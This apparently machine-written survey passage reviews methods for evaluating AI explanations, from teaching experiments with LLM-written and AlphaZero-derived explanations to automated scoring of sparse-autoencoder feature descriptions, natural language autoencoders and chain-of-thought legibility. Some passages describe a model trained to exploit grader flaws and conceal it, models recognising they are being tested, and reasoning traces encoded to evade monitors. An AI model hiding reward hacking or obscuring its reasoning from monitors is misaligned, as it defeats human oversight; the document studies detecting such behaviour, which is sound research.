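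Experts had to design templates by hand to turn the Island Game rules into explanations, and each new subject would need new templates. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this work with language models. Their subject was finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit, and participants had to choose which test to run first.

A good test rules out about half of the possible faults whatever its result. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide on average:

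expected information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here the test splits the possible faults into two groups, and p is the smaller group's share. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit, and a test that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

A rule-learning system first learned the strategy from example circuits. Two language models trained on code then described its rules in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three LLM judges, language models that grade explanations in place of people, scored these explanations higher than the handmade templates from earlier teaching experiments, including the Island Game.

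The researchers read the top quarter of the explanations and found that some high-scoring ones for one part of the task made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. They chose correct explanations for the trial with people, so that such errors would not be the reason for any failure to teach.

They recruited 150 people through the online research platform Prolific and kept data from 144. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also saw explanations written by the language models, and 42 saw short explanations written by experts. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on circuits, a similar problem with blocked water pipes, or searching an ordered list.

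The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first item. On circuits, those given expert-written explanations scored higher than those given examples alone (Cohen's d = 1.08) or LLM-written explanations (d = 0.97). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a value above 0.8 is usually considered large. The LLM-written explanations were no better than examples alone.

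These large effects are tentative, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and the three groups averaged fewer than 20 people. When they divided people further by reading time, expert-written explanations helped the slower readers search lists and the quicker readers find blocked pipes. A benefit that appears in different subgroups for different tasks could easily be due to chance. Expert-written explanations did not significantly help the participants as a whole either, so the study is weak evidence that language models in particular are bad teachers.

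The study is better evidence against relying on the judges, since their high scores did not correspond to a detectable benefit for learners. The judges' instructions included depth and level of detail among the criteria. The expert-written explanations were brief and focused on the main rule, while the others were longer. We therefore cannot separate the effects of author and length, and the language models might have taught better if the researchers had asked for two or three sentences. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

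### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In the experiments described so far, the researchers already knew the right strategy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas that nobody had identified beforehand. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

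To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it picked with ones it rejected, using the network's internal activity at each step. They looked for a vector v, a list of weights on that activity, that satisfied this condition:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activity along the chosen continuation and z⁻ is the activity along a rejected one. The vector might represent something the chosen plan increases, such as control of space. With the inequality reversed, it might represent something the plan avoids. Among the vectors that met the condition, the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. They used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because these were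 more likely to involve advanced ideas.

Many candidates were either familiar or useful in only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To check whether a concept was teachable, they first found positions that illustrated it. They then chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

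To check for novelty, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the vector more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 would pass both filters. A concept that some players know can still pass the novelty filter if it is rare in recorded games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-stage test. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

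| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which does not fit the number of puzzles. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

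A larger problem is that the experiment had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they had practised, or because the solutions had taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and there were so few that a random split could have put more of the hard ones in the first test.

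The researchers did have a suitable comparison for the student network. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when they trained it on positions that exemplified a concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's continuations for random positions in the same way, though few players are this strong. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

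### Credit for ideas that experts would reject

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This looks like a bad trade, because players are taught that a queen is worth nine points and the two pieces six together. The trade would have lost the game if the black pawn had still been on its original square, but with the pawn moved, White is better.

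A list of expert criteria like T-FIX's would probably include the advice not to trade a queen for less valuable pieces, so an explanation that recommended such a trade would lose marks. It earned credit in the teaching test because the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, despite calling the idea "not natural".

Strong chess programs may often depart from human concepts in this way. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in its deeper layers.

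Teaching tests need expert approval unless there is another way to decide which answers are right. AlphaZero's moves are a reasonable standard because it plays better than the people it taught. Medicine rarely has such a standard, and patient records can be misleading. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have helped people predict deaths in the hospitals that produced the data, so it would have passed a teaching test based on those records.

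### Learning the task without learning about the model

People can also learn a task from an explanation that misdescribes the model. Suppose trainee radiologists see lung maps for the X-ray classifier that relies on the metal marker. They learn to look for cloudy patches, and their diagnoses improve. The maps have a positive explanatory effect even though they are wrong about the classifier, and a chapter from a medical textbook might have a larger one.

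The faithful marker maps would help trainees only with X-rays from the same group of hospitals. Trainees who had learned to look for the marker would do worse on X-rays from other hospitals, so a developer who tested both kinds of map on patients from those hospitals would choose the unfaithful kind.

This was less of a concern in the experiments with Metagol and the Island Game, where the explanations came directly from the rules the programs had learned. In the chess study, the continuations came from AlphaZero, but the concept vectors only determined which positions the grandmasters saw. The grandmasters could have learned from those positions even if the vectors played no part in how AlphaZero chose its moves.

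## Automated scoring of descriptions of a model's internal features

The concept vectors in the chess study had no names, and the grandmasters had to work out from example positions what each one meant. Researchers who study language models usually want a written description instead, such as "active on words about scoring in sport". This kind of description explains a part of the model, not one output.

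When a language model processes text, each of its neurons (basic computing units) produces a number for every token, called the neuron's activity. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activity from a small number of active parts called features. A single autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to describe by hand.

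These descriptions are easier to check than most explanations because anyone with access to the model can measure when a feature is active. Researchers can use those measurements to check the claim that a feature responds to sports words, but they have no comparable measurement of what the model uses the feature for.

### Predicting activity from a description

Most current methods follow Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

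1. Software runs the small model on a large collection of text and saves the excerpts on which a neuron is most active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university course, give the numbers as the top 20 excerpts out of 50,000.
2. An LLM reads these excerpts, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short description.
3. An LLM simulator reads the description and predicts the neuron's activity on each token of further excerpts, without seeing the real values.

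The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. It is 1 when the two match perfectly, apart from differences of scale, and around 0 when the predictions are guesses. Here is an invented example for the description "words about scoring in sport".

| | She | scored | a | late | goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

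The simulator picks the right two words but gets their relative strength wrong, so the correlation is 0.79. A real test pools the tokens from several excerpts, typically some that strongly activate the neuron and some chosen at random.

OpenAI reported in a summary with the same title that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

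Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing, two yes-or-no tests that need less compute. In detection, an LLM reads a feature's description and an excerpt, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. If the description is "words about scoring in sports", the LLM should answer yes for "She scored a late goal" and no for "The train was late again". In fuzzing, some words in the excerpt are marked, and the LLM decides whether they fit the description. It should answer yes if "scored" and "goal" are marked in the first sentence, and no if "train" and "again" are marked in the second.

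Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected) / 2

An LLM that accepts 18 of 20 active excerpts and rejects 4 of 5 inactive ones scores (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85, while guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

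### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had another LLM list words and phrases that the description covered, and tested whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it.

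On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons were active (the recall). One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs, so the descriptions contained some information but were much less accurate than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

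A partly wrong description can score well because of the excerpts used to test it. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five excerpts with very high activity, all of which would contain "2000", and five random ones, which would hardly ever contain "2001". The description would probably get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. The error would show up only if someone deliberately tested "2001".

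Huang and colleagues' second objection was that a neuron can be active on a concept without affecting how the model uses it. In their example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capital cities.

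On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons chosen because they were active only on the relevant words worked far better. The model therefore had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the description scores did little to help find them. Even the better method needed hundreds of neurons at once, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. This may mean that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe, which is one reason later work has concentrated on features.

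Bills and colleagues also proposed a test that intervenes on the model. It replaces a neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht note that the team mostly used the correlation instead because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy. The replacement test would not fully answer the objection, because perfect predictions would leave the output unchanged whatever the neuron did. A high score therefore does not identify the neuron's role.

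Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, write separate descriptions of the text that activates a feature and of how the model's output changes when they amplify the feature. In their illustration, a feature is active on words about cats but makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features for which both were reliable. A label based only on the activating text would therefore be incomplete for most of these features.

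Liu and colleagues also have an LLM judge rate from 1 to 5 how well a third description connects the other two. Its ratings of 40 features agreed well with those of two researchers (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78). This supports using the judge to rate whether a connection makes sense. However, a sensible connection between cats and cuteness, for example, could still misdescribe how the model gets from one to the other.

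### The same feature with a different score

A score is of little use if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measured how stable four scores are: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activity occurs only on text that fits its description. The researchers used features from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, which is about 50 times larger, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment.

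They changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored the same features again. To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

The ICC would be 1 if each feature got the same score every time it was scored. The researchers treat values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature are no more alike than scores of different features. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

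| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection the text came from | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random choice of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| LLM that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

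Drawing different excerpts from the same collection was enough to make all four scores unreliable. Fuzzing was unreliable in every row, including the last, where the description's wording changed but its meaning did not. A low value in the first row is less concerning, because a feature that responds to computer code may really behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less convincing.

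Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with the differences between three kinds of sparse autoencoder, which many papers use the scores to measure. For all four scores and both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the kind of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of excerpts alone accounted for 59%, and the kind of autoencoder for less than 7%. The kind of autoencoder had its largest share for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% and the text collection for 50%.

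Comparing the sum of four sources of variation with a single source favours this conclusion, but in both of these cases one procedural choice alone affected scores more than the autoencoder did. A better defence of existing comparisons is that random errors in individual scores largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of features. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections. Two autoencoders scored with exactly the same procedure might therefore still be comparable on average, although average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Comparing scores from papers that used different procedures is much riskier.

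Averages do not help someone who wants to pick particular features, for example to amplify them and change the model's behaviour. When features were scored by simulation, detection or purity on different random draws of excerpts, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

### Scoring well without reading the description

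A test can give stable results and still contain a clue to the right answers. Repeating the test under different conditions would not reveal the clue, because it would be there every time. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Chen looked for such clues in the way public tests are built.

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their descriptions, stores the results of fuzzing tests on GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 active and five inactive excerpts. In an active excerpt, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activity. An inactive excerpt has no activity to mark, so the software marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activity in the active excerpts, rounded up. Because this count includes tokens below the 30% threshold, inactive excerpts get more marks on average (3.6) than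 active ones (1.9).

Chen wrote a rule that uses only this difference, not the description or the words in the excerpt. For example, if the software puts four marks in each inactive excerpt in a test, the rule rejects every excerpt with exactly four marks and accepts the rest. Across 1,001 tests of 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the LLMs that were given the descriptions.

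This comparison favours the rule, because the rule is given the number of marks that the inactive excerpts get. A version that infers this number by rejecting the excerpts with the most marks in each test scored 0.905 on the same features. Chen then fixed this version before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the LLMs scored 0.844. On 27 tests of features from the larger model Gemma 2, it scored 0.837 and the LLMs scored 0.794, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Chen reconstructed the marks because Neuronpedia had not kept them. The site's published code produced the same marks and the stored order of the excerpts.

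The files that OpenAI released for its simulation tests list each neuron's five most active excerpts first. For a sample of 400 neurons, predicting uniform activity on the first five excerpts and none on the others gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have exploited it, but the comparison shows that a method can outscore GPT-4 without distinguishing between words in the same excerpt.

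The LLMs in the fuzzing tests also did not seem to be counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive excerpts had the same pattern of marks, the mark-counting rule fell to chance (0.499), while Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is still weaker evidence for a description than it appears, because a program that has never seen the description can score higher on the same test. ConSim's label-leaking baseline showed much the same weakness in simulatability tests.

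These results do not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Chen tested one published difference of 0.03 between two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, and removing the clue from the marks changed it by only 0.004. For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen also compared simulation scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts with scores on new excerpts that did not reveal where the activity peaked. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, and a test planned in advance found no evidence that the clue had reordered the features. However, the test also found nothing when Chen planted a clue, so it might have missed a real effect.

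To check whether a scorer uses the description, Chen gave it descriptions that belonged to other features. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers instead of writing text. On the new excerpts, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it had the right description, and 0.013 when it had a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the descriptions, although even 0.331 is a modest correlation.

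Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a description only if the right description scores higher than the best rule that ignores descriptions, and a shuffled description does not. This is a stricter version of the no-explanation baseline and takes little compute.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested feature descriptions by scrambling models' weights, as researchers had done with heat maps. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers, in some versions keeping the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input). They then trained sparse autoencoders on the normal and randomised models, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features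 from each autoencoder.

In the larger models, the features of the randomised versions had fuzzing scores close to those of the trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of a one-layer model had also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

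The descriptions of the randomised models' features may well be correct. A network with random weights still produces similar activity each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "the". An LLM can easily describe such a feature and predict when it will be active. The high score is accurate, but the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the model has learned.

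Heap and colleagues found that the two kinds of model do differ in how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one token or a few throughout the network. In the trained models, activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. But this measure can't replace a description score, because a feature that responds to unrelated words for no reason would also have widely spread activity, and the control had the most spread.

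### Finding the odd one out

A feature may get a low score because it has no clear meaning or because the LLM described it badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid the problem of bad descriptions by scoring features without them. They also argue that people can grasp some patterns from examples without being able to put them into words.

In the intruder test, a person or an LLM reads five short excerpts. A feature is active at similar strength in four of them and inactive in the fifth, the intruder. The active tokens are highlighted, and so are random tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is how often the reader picks out the intruder, and guessing would score 20%.

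The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the active excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. A capable LLM can therefore stand in for a person quite well on this test, although Llama 3.1 8B did noticeably worse, with a correlation of 0.64. The people generally scored higher than Claude, which suggests Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. However, both people had designed the test,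 and readers less used to looking at features might do worse.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that uses much less computation, without an LLM reading the excerpts. A small network converts each excerpt into a list of numbers, and software checks whether the active excerpts resemble one another more than they resemble inactive ones. These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores, probably because the method compares whole excerpts and largely ignores which token was active.

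The intruder test measures comprehensibility in a narrow sense, whether people can see what a feature's examples have in common. If a feature was active only on "the", people would very easily tell its examples from an intruder, even if the feature came from a randomised model. The test also doesn't produce a description that the researcher can use or check.

### Rebuilding the activity from text

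Sparse autoencoders split a model's activity into parts that someone then has to label, whereas natural language autoencoders produce text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders at Anthropic and used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the model's activity at one token, a long list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The researchers train both copies together and reward the verbalizer when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

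FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activity / average squared error of always guessing the mean activity)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstructing from the text is no better than guessing the mean. If the reconstruction error is 30% of the error from guessing the mean, the FVE is 0.7. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

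The score doesn't require the text to be readable. The two copies could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To keep the text readable, the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each, then train both copies on these guesses before the main training. During the main training, they penalise the verbalizer for writing too differently from how it wrote at the start. The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

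The explanations were tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

The explanations often mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, such as a source on Korean history that it never cited. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 explanations at 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for claims about people or things named in it, and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the original, but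 they cannot use it to check claims about what the model was thinking.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. Rebuilding a state of the model requires information that identifies the state, not an explanation of what it does.

In one example, an explanation contains two claims: that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to identify the state, so the second, which a safety researcher would care about, may add nothing to the score. Replacing the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words made the reconstructor produce different numbers.

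*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. An LLM judge rated only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text as accurate, down from 21% before the main training, and only 0.7% of the second's.

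Part of the reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else. When the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each guess, which described the end of the text, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small model and less training data than Anthropic had, and the Opus 4.6 explanations are much more accurate. But it shows that FVE can be high even when the text is almost entirely false.

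Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other checks besides the FVE. In one, they deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, though the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstruction depends on a claim's closeness to the right topic rather than its truth. They add that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the check did not cover claims about the model's thinking.

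Other checks change the model's internal activity and observe its output. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the explanation indicated that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, rebuilt the activity from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's real activity. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a rhyme from the edited text, such as "mouse". In another test, the model tended to give even numbers, against the user's request, because a hidden instruction rewarded them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often.

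Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output. They object to calling the second one a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards even numbers, might respond the same way to the same edit. They also point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. That seems right, but it is more a criticism of the score than of the researchers, who present the explanations as hypotheses to test by other means.

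Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

In another test, AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The right answer was known because people had planted the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld are concerned with ordinary models, for which nobody has a record of a hidden aim to compare with the text.

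The disagreement is sharpest over whether a model privately recognises that it is being tested. The explanations mentioned being tested more often on safety tests than in ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote the test prompts to look realistic, these mentions decreased or did not increase. They became more frequent when the researchers added a pattern of activity associated with being tested, and less frequent when the researchers subtracted it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same results.

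This alternative explains the first two findings well. It explains the third less convincingly, because that pattern came from comparing matched prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. Even so, adding the idea of a test to the model's activity could make the verbalizer write about tests whether or not the model had concluded anything about its own situation.

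## Whether people can follow a model's written reasoning

A natural language autoencoder needs extra training to put a model's activity into words, but many language models already write a reasoning trace before they answer. People often read this trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Most of the measures described so far work poorly on reasoning traces. Traces are long, averaging more than 5,000 tokens per problem for some models. Models write them to reach an answer, and training mostly rewards the answer, so it does little to make the writing clear. A trace may also include false starts, which experts would mark down under the criteria for written explanations. There is no reference trace to compare it with, because most problems can be solved in several ways. Prediction tests do work on traces, but a trace can help someone predict a model's answers without being easy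 to follow. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the trace.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is 4 if an unaided person can understand the whole trace and 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question. Coverage is 4 if the trace contains all the reasoning the person who asked the question would need to reach the answer, and 0 if it contains none. An LLM judge assigns both scores, guided by worked examples in which a model is asked for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and answers 5.

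| Reasoning trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows every step of the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers in the calculation | 2 | 2 |
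| Shows every step, then rejects the result and calculates 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last trace gets full marks, although a reader who followed it to the end would expect the answer to be 2.92. Emmons and colleagues want to know whether someone looking for bad reasoning could find it in the text, so the necessary steps only need to appear somewhere in the trace. But the reader can't tell from the trace why the model went back to 5.

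The researchers score only hard problems that the model solved. A model may not need its reasoning trace to solve an easy problem, so the trace could be a justification unrelated to how the model found the answer. Wrong answers often come with muddled traces, so including them would confuse a model's clarity with its capability. These exclusions make the scores easier to interpret, but the scores don't cover the traces behind wrong answers.

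To check the judge, Emmons and colleagues damaged good traces. They first did this by hand for one chemistry problem, revising the judge's instructions until its scores matched their own, and then used software to damage many more traces. Encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or swapping words for unrelated ones reduced legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high. Language models can often decode these encodings, yet the judge gave the encoded traces low legibility scores, so it seems to have followed its instruction to imagine an unaided person, at least in obvious cases.

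The researchers then scored five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Legibility (Pro, Flash) | Coverage (Pro, Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8, 99.7 | 99.4, 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9, 99.9 | 97.9, 98.0 |
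| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7, 99.6 | 96.7, 96.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.2, 97.8 | 98.1, 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3, 93.6 | 95.3, 94.0 |

No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The judge marked some down for being repetitive or convoluted, and DeepSeek R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Coverage was lower when a crucial step was a guess that the trace didn't label as one, or when the model's answer didn't appear in its trace.

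Emmons and colleagues added the second judge to test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own traces, but both judges are Gemini models, so the comparison cannot rule out a preference for Gemini's style. A judge from another developer would have been a better check.

No person rated the traces in the table. A judge with graduate-level chemistry knowledge may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap, and it can process thousands of words without the fatigue that a human reader would feel. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's ability implicitly determines which steps a trace may skip. The damaged traces do not show whether the judge can follow reasoning that people can't, because a person would find most of those traces unreadable too. A harder test would check whether the judge can distinguish traces that only a specialist can follow from traces that the person asking the question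 can also follow.

### Letting a weaker model finish the problem

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test how well a much weaker model can use a reasoning trace, instead of relying on a judge's opinion. They give the weaker model the beginning of the trace, as though it had written it itself, and have it finish the problem. They repeat this, adding three sentences each time, until the weaker model has the whole trace. If the trace leaves out steps that only a strong model can fill in, the weaker model should get stuck.

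Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the portions:

transfer utility = (sum of the weaker model's accuracy at each portion) / (number of portions)

The researchers divide each trace into 50 portions. This invented example uses five and compares traces from two strong models that solved the same problems.

| Share of the trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
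|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's accuracy, traces by model A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Weaker model's accuracy, traces by model B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The weaker model does equally well with either complete trace, perhaps because both end with the answer. Model A scores higher because its traces start helping the weaker model earlier.

A model could also score well by stating the answer in its first sentence. A second-order score is meant to catch this. It records the portion at which the weaker model first gets each problem right, and measures how evenly these points are spread:

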